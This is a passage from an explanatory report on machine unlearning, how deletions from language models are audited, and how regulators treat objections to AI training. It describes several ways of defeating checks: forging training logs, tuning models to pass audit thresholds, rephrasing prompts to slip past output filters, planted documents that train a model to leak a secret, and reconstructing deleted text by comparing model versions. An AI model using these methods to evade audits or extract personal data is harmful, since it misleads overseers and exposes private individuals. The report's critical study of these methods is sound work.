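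Audit results also depend on the format of the answer. After the prompt attack, an unlearned model got 53.9% of the biology questions right when it chose a letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. The format can also reverse the ranking of methods. By one measure of memorisation, RMU and NPO both reduced what a model knew when it had to prefer the correct letter over all other tokens. When it had to write out the answer, the measured knowledge still fell with RMU but rose with NPO.

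A further criticism concerns audits that use soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that an auditor feeds into the model in place of words and adjusts until the model produces a chosen text. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted how many soft tokens it took to obtain answers from TOFU. A Llama 2 model that had learned the answers needed 2.95 on average, versions that had since unlearned them needed between 3.06 and 3.40, and the original Llama 2, which had never been trained on TOFU's invented authors, needed 3.07. Obtaining an answer with so few soft tokens therefore doesn't show that unlearning failed.

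One soft token was enough to make a model write 150 random characters, and ten produced more than 400. The random strings had not been in the weights, so producing a text this way does not show that the model had retained it. The auditor must also know the text in advance to search for soft tokens that produce it, so a stranger could not use the attack to find out where someone works.

### Which findings hold up

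The criticisms don't account for the simplest failures, because neither a request to be obedient nor a rephrased question contains facts about anyone. Chen and colleagues themselves report that a Llama model trained to forget Harry Potter revealed all the unlearned information when they reworded the prompts by hand in its chat format. This also answers part of the objection about format, since people talk to chatbots in ordinary sentences rather than choosing between lettered options.

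New information from the test itself cannot explain the differences found in three audits, because each had a proper comparison. In Goel and colleagues' tests, retraining left almost no residual knowledge, while every approximate method left some. Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared their results with retraining, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues decided at random which data each model would see. All three audits show that the data's influence remains, but not that an outsider could recover a personal fact.

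The evidence from further training is mixed. If a model regains abilities that the training texts did not cover, it had probably kept them. High scores after training on the forget set itself, or on closely related questions, are much weaker evidence. Results with soft tokens should be ignored, and those with long optimised prompts need to be compared with results from a control model that never knew the answers.

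Responding to these criticisms can also make an audit understate what a model knows, because a test that looks only at whole sentences may miss knowledge that a test with letters overstates. Feng and colleagues therefore treat a memorisation test as proof that unlearning failed if the model still reproduces a text from a much shorter prompt, but as inconclusive if it does not. They also want auditors to report results in several formats and to state how much information a test could have introduced.

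### From invented authors to one real person

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 14 billion weights, while the model in the example has 400 billion. Larger models memorise after fewer repetitions, so there may be more to remove. These results don't show how much an unlearning method would leave behind at that size.

It probably matters more that TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning, while a real person's come from pretraining. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, NPO reduced the score for invented authors from about 0.73 to between 0.13 and 0.26, but left the score for real celebrities above its original level of 0.79. The models and settings differed, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method will work for people a model learned about from the web.

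Celebrities are also an imperfect substitute, because far more than 300 documents mention them and a model may hold a fact about them in many forms. The person in the example falls between the two groups, perhaps closer to the celebrities for a job that 100 documents mention and closer to an invented author for a detail in one forum post.

The biggest problem for auditors is the lack of a suitable earlier model for comparison. When the facts are invented, researchers can use the model from before it learned them. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* used such a model as its reference and correctly accepted the retrained version in 44 of 45 cases. For someone in the pretraining data, the last model without their documents is usually an early checkpoint that can barely write. If the unlearned chatbot names the person's employer correctly, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the answer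 came from the documents it was meant to unlearn, a guess or a page the developer is allowed to keep.

An audit of one person also needs many questions. Suppose an auditor draws *n* questions at random from everything a user might ask, and none of them reveals anything. The largest share *q* of revealing questions that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, follows from:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Chen and colleagues had 16 questions for the smallest TOFU test, which gives a *q* of 17%. An auditor needs about 300 questions to bring *q* below 1%. Running them would cost only a few cents at the rates in the example. Writing them is harder, because the auditor has to know the facts and so must keep a copy of the information that the person wants deleted.

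## Can an outsider verify that a deletion took place?

In most of the audits in the previous section, researchers had run the unlearning themselves, so nobody doubted which procedure had been used. A person who objects usually gets only a message saying that the developer has complied. They can question the chatbot, but a model that still holds their data can pass that test with an output filter. A regulator can demand the weights, the training data and the logs, while a hired auditor sees only what the contract allows. Even full access may not show whether the deletion took place, because a dishonest developer controls most of the evidence.

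### Why the weights cannot prove a deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can prove unlearning from a model's weights. The argument has five steps:

1. On the usual definition, a developer has unlearned a record if training without that record could have produced the same weights.
2. A training step depends on a batch of records only through their average gradient.
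3. Different batches can have the same average, or very nearly the same.
4. Anyone checking a training log has to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation comes out slightly differently on different hardware.
5. The developer can therefore keep its weights and rewrite the log, replacing each batch that contained the record with one that did not but leads to almost the same step.

The unchanged model could then plausibly have been trained without the record, so by the definition in step 1, the developer has unlearned the record without doing anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that outsiders can only check whether the developer ran a particular procedure, and only if that procedure allows inspection.

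To see how the replacement works, suppose the one-weight model from the first section now moves its weight halfway towards the average of a batch of two examples. The values 4 and 10 average 7, and so do 6 and 8. Either batch moves the weight from 0 to 3.5, so the result doesn't show which batch the developer used.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a training step that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the batch that led closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance from the recorded weights was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew from only a sixtieth of the data.

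In the running example, one training step costs about $53. Trying 100 replacement batches for each of the 300 affected steps would cost $1.6 million, compared with $50 million for retraining. Replacing only the person's document in each batch should cost much less, because the developer could reuse the calculation for the rest of the batch.

### Can a developer really forge its log?

The mathematical proof behind the argument assumes that the developer can choose the batch size and keep collecting new data. It shows that almost any dataset belongs to a larger one whose log a developer could forge, but not that a particular developer could forge the log it already has.

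*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that forgeries are often easy to spot. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the error was several orders of magnitude larger than in an honest repetition. When the forger replaced one record among 2,000, the results varied, and the error was sometimes close to that of an honest repetition. An objection resembles the second case, but the person's document in the running example is an even smaller share of its batch, at one part in 32,000.

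*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under some assumptions, that a randomly drawn record almost never imitates another record's gradient. The result does not cover data engineered to do so, which is what a dishonest developer would use.

Step 4 may be the easiest to challenge. DeepSeek's reproducible calculations should let an auditor repeat a training run exactly, so the auditor would not have to accept near matches. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other data could have produced a particular training step. These conditions are quick to check and held at every checkpoint sampled in the experiments. If both results carry over to large language models, a complete log would be much better evidence than Thudi and colleagues allow, although the weights alone would still prove nothing.

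The argument also applies only to proving that a deletion succeeded, not to showing that one failed. If a model still reproduces a long random string that appeared only in a deleted document, the deletion has failed, even if the log records it as complete.

### Checking the procedure

The most direct check is for an auditor to start from a saved checkpoint, repeat the logged steps and see whether they lead to the next checkpoint. The auditor needs the weights, the data and the software. In the running example, with its 600 checkpoints, repeating one interval between checkpoints costs about $83,000, and repeating them all costs as much as the original training. An auditor who checks only a few intervals can miss a forged step in another.

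Approximate unlearning is far easier to check than retraining. An auditor with the old weights, the forget and retain texts and the exact settings can repeat the procedure for about $10 and compare the results. A match shows that the developer ran the method, but not that the method removed the documents' influence. Retraining certainly removes that influence, but is very expensive to verify.

Other schemes don't require the developer to hand over its data. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) describes two. One runs the unlearning in a protected part of a processor, which certifies which program it ran. The other uses cryptography to prove that the developer carried out the stated calculation on a dataset it had committed to beforehand. If the hardware or the cryptography is sound, a false certificate is practically impossible.

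*zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim, and adds defences against two known ways of forging batches. General-purpose proof systems could in theory cover any model but take impractically long to run, according to *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023). The training run in the example would require proving 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

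A dishonest developer could still cheat before the calculation starts. It could leave a paraphrase of the person's forum post in the dataset, or swap the post for a forged record with the same effect, and the proof would be valid. Thudi and colleagues therefore want more controls on where training data come from. An auditor must also check that the chatbot runs on the model named in the proof and that the old model is not still in use elsewhere.

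### Records planted in advance

An outsider with no access to the developer's systems can prepare a test by adding a canary to the data before training. Help Net Security's *New observational auditing framework takes aim at machine learning privacy leaks* describes a canary as an artificial record that testers add to see whether a model memorises it. Tang and colleagues describe a related scheme in which users hide a trigger in their data that makes the model respond in an unusual way. The users then ask for their data to be removed, and the trigger should stop working once it has been.

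False alarms are rare if the canary is random. A model that was not trained on a planted six-digit number has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it on one attempt. Missed failures to delete are the bigger problem, because a model that never memorised the number passes the test even if the developer deleted nothing. A single planted post among 15 trillion tokens would probably leave nothing recoverable. Canaries are more promising where an auditor can plant many copies, such as through accounts on a service that trains on its users' chats.

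A developer could also pass the test by unlearning only the records that look like traps, or by filtering out the triggers. It is too late to use a canary for the 300 documents, because they were in the training data before anyone thought of testing them.

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) describes a leak that persists even when the developer follows the unlearning procedure correctly. Ordinary-looking documents train a model to reveal a secret in response to a particular prompt. The deletion request does not cover these documents, so they stay in the retain set, and training on that set preserves the leak. After unlearning, the prompt still recovered the secret every time. The study's unlearning verifier flagged almost none of the test cases, and no other single audit caught them all.

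### Two audit schemes from 2026

In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) have an auditor check the membership inference test before using it on the unlearned model. The auditor retrains a model without the forget set and runs the test on it. If the score falls outside the range of 0.45 to 0.55, which is close to chance, the auditor rejects the test.

Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small language models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 texts and then retrained them without 200 of these. With scientific abstracts, the retrained models scored 0.474 and 0.473. With book excerpts, they scored 0.122 and 0.257, so the test would have failed a perfect deletion. The comparison texts had come from different books, and when Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused texts from the same pool for the second model, its score rose to 0.523. *SMI* (2026) identifies a related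 weakness. Membership tests are trained on records that were used and records that were not, but unlearned records may resemble neither.

If the test is valid, an unlearned model must meet three conditions at once:

- The membership score is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The model's error on the forget set has moved at least half as far as retraining would move it, while the error on the retain set has moved by no more than a fifth of that distance.
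- Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has risen by no more than 10% on the retained texts and on new ones.

Three approximate methods failed in every version tested. Four of seven settings for gradient ascent with retain training had good average membership scores, but they raised perplexity on the retained texts at least twelvefold. The second condition also needs care, because for the abstracts, an ordinary update that deleted nothing moved the error on the forget set by 13% of the retraining distance.

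This scheme requires the original model, the unlearned model, the training data and several retraining runs. That is feasible for fine-tuning, but in the example each run would cost $50 million. Gulati and Wunder give no overall error rate, and they could hardly estimate one from three runs per setting. An auditor who retrains independently is hard to fool about the reference model, but the developer could still tune a model until it meets the published thresholds, or submit one model and deploy another.

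*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) aims to let developers give users evidence of deletion. The developer compares the probabilities that the old and new models assign to each text. The deletion counts as auditable if the gap is large for the texts requested for deletion and small for the retained ones. Eight of the eleven methods compared on TOFU passed this test, but none of them also met all three other criteria: forgetting well, preserving the model's abilities and not revealing what had been unlearned.

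For methods that don't produce a clear gap, an extra training stage creates one, pushing the gap on texts whose deletion was requested towards an average factor of about 400 per token. The audit then measures a gap that the developer has just trained into the model. This gap is evidence that the model treats these texts differently, but it doesn't show that their influence is gone.

In the second stage, the original model drafts an answer to each user's question. The system compares the draft's likelihood under both models and discards it if the gap is too large. So a model trained on the person's documents keeps running behind what amounts to an output filter. The developer also calculates the audit score, so a dishonest developer could falsely report a good one. The method may help control disclosure, but calling it evidence of deletion is misleading.

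### Comparing two versions reveals what changed

An honest auditor can learn a lot about a deletion by comparing the model before and after it. *TAPE* (2025) bases its audit on this comparison, so it needs no planted records. But anyone else with both versions can learn from the same comparison, and even a thorough deletion doesn't prevent this, because the old model still differs from the new one.

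Gulati and Wunder measured how well the change in a model's error picks out the deleted texts after exact retraining. This method and another, which also uses gradients, scored between 0.994 and 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. If only one text in 101 had been deleted, they estimate that 37% to 79% of the flagged texts would actually have been deleted. In the running example, with 300 deleted documents among 30 billion, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 30 million others. A stranger would learn little from such a list, but a former partner who wants to know whether one particular post was deleted can test that post without searching the corpus.

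Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, went further and reconstructed deleted text. Their attack scores each possible next word like this:

score = new probability × (old probability / new probability)^w

Here *w* sets how much the change between versions counts. Suppose the old model gives the person's real employer a probability of 30% and a more famous company 40%, while the new model gives them 5% and 45%. With w = 2, the real employer scores 1.8 and the famous company 0.36. The attacker therefore picks the real employer, although both models give the famous company a higher probability.

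The researchers fine-tuned two models on three datasets and repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the texts. They then gave the attack the first half of each deleted text. The table gives the percentage of second halves that it recovered exactly:

| Dataset and model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE, Llama 2 | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
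| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU, Llama 2 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| WMDP, Llama 2 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Retraining protected the texts well against people who had only the new model, but left them more exposed to people who also had the old one. Anyone may have kept a copy of the old model if its weights were published, whereas an attacker targeting a closed chatbot would need to have saved the old model's word probabilities before the deletion.

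The risk is probably smaller for one person's web documents. In these experiments, both versions started from the same pretrained model, whereas two complete training runs would also differ randomly. The attacker must also know how each text begins.

Approximate unlearning has the same problem. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, introduces the Textual Unlearning Leakage Attack. The attacker compares a language model before and after unlearning to find out whether a text was removed and to reconstruct it. One version of the attack needs only the models' outputs, while another uses their weights. The paper also reports that a strict audit could still detect unlearned texts with very high confidence, so the deletion may be incomplete and also expose the person's data in a new way.

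Besides handling requests together, a developer can reduce this risk by limiting access to exact probabilities and withdrawing the old model.

### Audits can expose other people

Tang and colleagues show that an audit can also reveal information about people who never asked for anything. They assume a developer who may carry out only part of the promised update, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about others in the data. The auditor sees only the model's answers, with some random error. For convex models, the kind with a bowl-shaped loss, they prove a limit that for large datasets is roughly:

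auditor's advantage ≥ κ × (1 − missed cheats − false accusations)

The advantage measures how much better than guessing the auditor can tell whether a particular retained record was in the training data. Kappa (κ), capped at 1 here, depends mainly on how similarly that record and the deleted ones affect the model.

Tang and colleagues found a κ of at least about 0.2 for the most exposed records when a deletion covered up to a tenth of the data. If an audit misses 5% of cheats and wrongly accuses 5% of honest developers, that κ gives the auditor an advantage of at least 0.18, so the auditor guesses correctly at least 59% of the time instead of 50%. Most other records were hardly exposed, and larger deletions reduced the risk for each person. An auditor could avoid the leak by choosing questions that reveal nothing about the retained records, but would first have to know those records.

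The proof doesn't cover neural networks, though experiments with small ones showed the same tension. Deleting one person's data from 15 trillion tokens would probably change the model's answers so little that this kind of audit could not detect cheating.

### How often should a regulator inspect?

Audits cost money, and a developer will weigh the chance of getting caught against the damage that thorough unlearning does to its model. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model this as a game. The developer chooses ε, the limit from certified removal, where a lower value means a stricter deletion. The regulator chooses the number of inspections, *m*. Each costs *c*, and a single failed one leads to a fine *p* and an order to unlearn properly. The chance of detection is:

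1 − e^(−mε)

A regulator that takes the developer's ε as given does best with (1/ε) × ln(pε/c) inspections, or none if ε is at most c/p. If a fine is worth 20 inspections, this gives:

| Developer's ε | Best number of inspections | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

The number of inspections needed falls again when unlearning is least strict, because careless unlearning is easy to detect. In the model, developers unlearn less strictly as deletion requests increase, to protect the quality of their AI systems. The regulator should therefore inspect less often when fines are high and requests are numerous. Lin and colleagues see a parallel in China's 2025 rules, which call for fewer audits, but a loose comparison of China and the EU is weak support for this result.

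They also prove that a regulator always gets a higher payoff by announcing its number of inspections in advance. This payoff combines fine revenue, inspection costs and the strictness of deletion. A regulator that cares enough about revenue would announce fewer inspections, and developers would then delete less thoroughly, which would leave people who had objected worse off.

Several assumptions favour the regulator. It always has the best test theoretically possible, its inspections make independent errors, and it knows how much unlearning harms the model. But repeated tests of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, so their errors would not be independent. In the simulations, a developer caught cheating must reach ε = 0.1, but even a developer already at that level could still face a 50% chance of a fine (second row of the table).

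Lin and colleagues calibrated the game on a digit classifier with 7,850 weights. A language model with 400 billion weights has no usable certificate, so a regulator could not yet observe or enforce the ε that the calculation depends on.

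## What do developers do when someone objects, and do regulators accept it?

When someone objects after training, a developer can fairly cheaply leave the person's data out of future training runs, delete it from the stored dataset, or stop the chatbot from repeating it. The companies described here mostly offer to leave their own users' data out of future training and to stop the chatbot from repeating everyone else's. None of them promises to change an existing model.

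### A switch for account holders

People with an account can usually object by changing a setting. LinkedIn announced that it would start training AI models on EU members' data on 3 November 2025, with legitimate interest as its legal basis (TechRadar, *LinkedIn set to expand AI training on user profiles*). Members can turn this off, but LinkedIn states in a support document that "opting out does not affect training that has already taken place" (quoted in Windows Latest, *LinkedIn AI training on personal data*, 2025). Fortune (2024) had found almost the same sentence on LinkedIn's site a year earlier.

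It is less clear what happens to old posts that LinkedIn has collected but not yet used. LinkedIn promises not to train on members' data "going forward", which should cover these posts. But TechRadar reports that data gathered before a change to the setting takes effect stays in the training environment.

Anthropic is more precise about chats with its Claude models. It tells users of its consumer products, in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, that turning off the model improvement setting keeps both new and stored chats out of future training runs. The chats stay in models that have already been trained and in training runs that have already started. Anthropic may also still use conversations that its safety classifiers flag to improve its internal safety models.

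The exception for runs in progress is not technically necessary. In the running example, a run takes 65 days and the person's 300 documents are spread evenly across it. If the person objects on day 10, the developer could skip the roughly 254 documents it has not yet used, with almost no extra work. The other 46 would already have influenced the model.

Barczentewicz points out in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* that Meta goes further than Article 21 requires by accepting objections without reasons, from both users and non-users. The training covers public posts on Facebook and Instagram but not private ones. Meta planned to start training on 27 May 2025 and invited people to object beforehand. An objection from someone without an account is harder to honour because Meta has to find that person in other people's posts.

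### A request form for everyone else

The person in the example has no setting to change, because the developer took their documents from other people's websites. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* invites anyone, with or without an account, to ask that certain information stop appearing in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI notes that people sometimes call this an "erasure", "right to be forgotten" or "objection" request. It therefore treats the separate GDPR rights to object and to erasure as one request about outputs.

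The applicant must supply links to chats that contain the information, detailed reasons for removing it and proof of identity. OpenAI may still refuse after weighing many factors, including whether the person has a public role, how old and how sensitive the information is, whether it came from an official source, and whether it dates from the person's childhood.

These criteria resemble the ones the EU's Court of Justice set for search engines in 2014, when it let people have links removed from search results for their name. They fit Article 21 less well, because it concerns the person's own situation and puts the main burden of justification on the controller. OpenAI asks the person to explain why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. An objection to an accurate and recent fact about someone's job might fail that test, even if the person has good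 reason to hide it from a violent former partner. OpenAI considers safety only as one factor among many.

A second OpenAI page, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, describes the right more broadly, as a right to object to the processing of personal information "by our models". It also states that models do not store or retain copies of their training data, which is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's finding that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. OpenAI acknowledges that responses may include personal information about people who appear many times online, and it removes duplicate texts to reduce the risk of repetition.

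OpenAI does not say on either page whether a successful request also removes documents from its datasets or keeps them out of the next training run. Its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists an opt-out from training, but describes it as an option for users and their own content. Website owners can block OpenAI's crawler, but someone who wrote forum posts on another person's site cannot.

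Anthropic says it does not link personal data in scraped material to individuals, which limits its ability to find one person's data in response to a request. Article 11 of the GDPR allows this argument. People can contact the company if Claude's answers include their personal data, preferably with screenshots, the prompt they used or the relevant web addresses. In *How do you use personal data in model training?*, a page for business customers, Anthropic calls rights over training data limited and complex to act on. It adds that it trains Claude not to disclose personal data, even when asked. This protects everyone, not just people who object, but the audits of unlearned models give reason for caution, since a single prompt made one model give answers it had learned to refuse.

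| Company and group | What an objection can achieve | What the company states about existing models |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, members | no use in later training | training already done is unaffected |
| Anthropic, users of consumer products | new and stored chats stay out of later runs | the data stays in them |
| Anthropic, people in scraped text | a case-by-case review, mainly of Claude's answers | no offer of removal |
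| OpenAI, anyone | certain information may stop appearing in ChatGPT | no offer of removal |

The two procedures for scraped data work best for people who have caught the chatbot repeating something, such as their employer's name.

### How a name filter works, and how it fails

OpenAI does not explain how it keeps information out of ChatGPT's answers. The simplest output filter is a blocklist:

1. The operator adds the person's name to a list, with any known variants.
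2. The model writes its answer as usual.
3. Before the user receives the answer, software searches it for the names on the list.
4. If it finds one, the software cuts the answer off, deletes the passage or has the model try again.

Blocking a person's name in the model's answers can take effect within minutes and costs practically nothing, but it also blocks answers about other people with the same name. If 50 people share a name, one of them objects, and users ask about each of them equally often, 98% of the blocked answers concern someone who never objected. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name that thousands of people have. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

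The operator can narrow the filter by requiring a second detail, such as the employer. The filter then has to check the question along with the answer, because if a user types the person's name and asks where they work, the reply may contain only the name of a company.

Indirect descriptions are harder to block than names. A user can ask about "the chemistry teacher who sued the town council in 2015", and the model may reply with details of that teacher's illness. Neither the question nor the reply contains a name, so a blocklist has nothing to match. A blocklist can also miss nicknames, names in other alphabets and names spelled out letter by letter. The operator could have a second AI model judge whether an answer reveals something about a listed person. But that model would need a description of each person and of what to hide, so the operator would have to keep a file on the people who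 asked it to stop using their data.

Filters also have to withstand repeated attempts. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the answers that would reveal an address, and each rephrased question has an independent chance of getting through. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A determined former partner could make 100 attempts in an afternoon. The attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

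A blocklist can reveal who is on it. If a chatbot answers questions about most people in a small town but refuses for three of them, those three have probably objected. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (January 2026), the CNIL, the French data protection authority, therefore prefers general rules to a list. Software would detect names and other personal data in any answer and replace them with pseudonyms, unless the system is meant to produce personal data. Operators that still need a list should keep it secure and measure how much it helps outsiders identify the people on it.

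General rules treat everyone alike, which solves the problem of the three conspicuous refusals. But they are awkward for a general chatbot, because users want names in a summary of an email or an answer about a minister. The software would have to distinguish these cases from unwanted disclosures, and it seems bound to block some legitimate answers and let some unwanted disclosures through.

### The CNIL weighs harm against cost

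The CNIL has the most detailed guidance on existing models. It considers large language models generally not anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures. People can therefore exercise their rights over the model as well as the dataset. How much the developer must do depends on how competing considerations are weighed.

The CNIL weighs the person's interests against the developer's freedom to conduct a business. For the person, it considers how sensitive the data is and what harm its disclosure could cause. It also considers false statements, such as a chatbot wrongly describing someone as a criminal or as dead. For the developer, it considers how feasible the remedy is, how much computing, staff and money it would require, and its environmental impact.

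It gives two examples. In the first, a public figure wants to be erased from a language model that correctly describes the official functions of such people. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In the second, an insurance model reveals the settlement of a real person's claim. The developer must in principle propose a solution, even though that person had not objected to being in the training data. Someone who did not object before training can therefore still object later.

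The CNIL lets a developer cite the cost of retraining the whole model, although Article 21 does not mention cost. This is a considerable concession, because every developer of a large model can make the same argument against nearly any individual's objection.

The CNIL still considers retraining the most effective remedy, and developers can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. If the next run will not finish within the one to three months that the GDPR allows for a reply, the developer can use filters in the meantime. A filter can replace retraining permanently only if retraining is disproportionate and the developer demonstrates that the filter is effective and robust. The CNIL takes "robust" to mean that nobody can circumvent the filter, a standard that hardly any filter for a public chatbot would meet if it were applied literally.

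A developer that sells its model to other companies must also give them a way to apply the filter, although this is of little use when the model's weights are published.

In the running example, the CNIL's test would probably lead to a filter for the person's employer and the removal of the 300 documents before the next training run, since nobody would require a developer to spend $50 million to hide one job title. With one run a year, the filter would have to work for eight months on average. For a model with 3 billion weights, which costs about $13,000 to retrain, the balance could easily favour retraining, particularly if the model reveals someone's illness. The right would then be more effective against small developers than against the companies whose chatbots most people use.

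The CNIL's two main remedies do not include approximate unlearning, although the CNIL leaves room for other effective methods and calls research on unlearning promising. Each attempt costs about $10 in computing, so a developer could not easily call the method too expensive. The developer would have to show that it works, and the audits suggest that this is the difficult part. The CNIL warns that if the techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

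The CNIL also recommends that developers of generative models set up a procedure for testing whether a model has retained someone's data. If the tests find nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the developer should tell the person that the model may have memorised their data. A general statement that models do not keep copies of their training data is not enough.

Under the guidance, a developer that cannot identify people in its dataset does not have to keep the data just so that it can retrain later. This reduces the conflict with storage limitation, but it also creates a questionable incentive to delete the corpus, which makes retraining, the strongest remedy, unavailable.

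### The EDPB requires filters now and perhaps unlearning later

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026*, published for consultation in July 2026, acknowledge that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model. The EDPB lists this among the consequences for the people concerned, and the more serious those consequences are, the less likely a developer can rely on legitimate interest at all. The CNIL treats the same difficulty as a reason to accept less than full removal. The two positions are compatible because the difficulty of removal is a reason for more caution before training and limits what an authority can reasonably demand afterwards.

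The draft is stricter for special categories of data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies, and a scraper will inevitably collect some by accident. To deal with this, the EDPB borrows from *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice applied the prohibition to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer can benefit from the same reasoning if its situation is similar enough, it collected the data unintentionally and it takes measures at every stage:

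- Before collection, it filters out such data and excludes websites that typically contain it.
- After collection, it deletes such data as soon as it finds any, or when someone plausibly points it out.
- During development, it tests whether anyone can extract the data from the model, and adds output filters.
- After release, it monitors the answers and immediately blocks any such data that appears.

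In the longer term, developers should also consider unlearning. If an algorithm can guarantee the deletion of specific data, the EDPB would accept it as a possible alternative to filters or retraining. Ordinary approximate unlearning cannot guarantee deletion, and certified removal is not yet usable for large language models.

This makes it easier for the person in the example to get a post on a patients' forum removed from the dataset than a staff page. The person only has to show plausibly that the post concerns their health, and the draft does not let the developer weigh the request against its own interests. For the existing model, the developer handles both texts with a filter.

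### Does hiding data reduce the harm?

A post on the law-firm blog Privacy World criticises the EDPB's reliance on output filters. In the test for legitimate interest, safeguards count in the developer's favour because they reduce the interference with people's rights. The post argues that an output filter does not reduce that interference, because the data remains in the weights and the filter only keeps it out of the model's responses. On this view, an authority that gives credit for filters is measuring the developer's effort instead of the effect on people.

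The post also rejects the comparison with search engines. The Court could be flexible with search engines because they can remove a result for one person when asked, and others can check that they did. A developer cannot do this with a trained model.

The first argument goes too far, because a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out an address does reduce one harm, disclosure. But the EDPB also counts people's interest in controlling their own data, and a filter does nothing for that. Filtering is also more like search engine delisting than the post suggests. When a search engine delists a page for someone's name, the page stays online and other searches can still find it, so delisting also only hides information. The important difference is that delisting is more reliable, because a search engine can match a web address exactly, while a model can express the same fact in many ways.

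Barczentewicz argues the opposite, on grounds of proportionality. If the duty to "no longer process" someone's data meant deleting every trained model containing it, nobody could train such models in the EU. Relying on consent would not help, because people can withdraw it, which would raise the same question. It is therefore reasonable to read the law as satisfied when developers let everyone object before training, without giving reasons, even if existing models stay in use.

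This argument is convincing for Meta's users, who received a notification and had time to respond. It is less convincing for people whose data a developer scraped without their knowledge, because they had no realistic chance to object in advance. For them, a prior opt-out cannot make up for the lack of a later remedy. Even without deleting the model, a developer can filter now, clean the dataset and leave the documents out of the next training run. The proportionality argument does not excuse it from any of these steps.

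### What Ireland has accepted

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead authority under the GDPR. The DPC reports that it dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X. Most of these engagements ended with recommendations.

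The Data Protection Commission's report on this work, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes the approach as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The Commission aims to influence products before any processing of personal data begins. Intervening then is sensible because removing the data afterwards is so difficult, but it does little for someone who objects to a finished model.

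The Data Protection Commission (DPC) follows the same pattern in its statements on individual companies. *DPC statement on Meta AI* says the regulator is monitoring the objection forms so that everyone concerned can object to the use of their public posts. The DPC also required Meta to submit a report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards work. *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* refers members to the switch in their settings and demands a similar report within five months of the start. Barczentewicz infers from the Meta statement that the DPC does not object to the company's plan, including its reliance on legitimate interest. That seems right, although not objecting to a plan falls short of formally approving it.

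The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took a similar position on LinkedIn. In its September 2025 update to *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024), the ICO welcomed simpler opt-out settings and more time to use them. It wants companies to give people a clear and simple way to object before training on their data. LinkedIn's opt-out does not affect earlier training, and the ICO did not object to that in its update.

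The DPC has been firmer where it considers the training itself unlawful. In 2024, it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from using personal data to train its AI model Grok, the first time it had used this urgent power. According to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*, X agreed to permanently stop using EU users' data for this purpose and to delete the datasets. The law firm mentions only the datasets, and any version of Grok already trained on them could still contain their influence.

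On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages and emails that their AI agents can access. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. The intrusion also affects people who write to someone with an AI agent and don't know that it can read their messages. The DPC reminds everyone of their right to opt out of AI training, but does not discuss models that companies have already trained. The companies dropped their plans before training, so there was presumably nothing to remove.

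### The Cologne ruling

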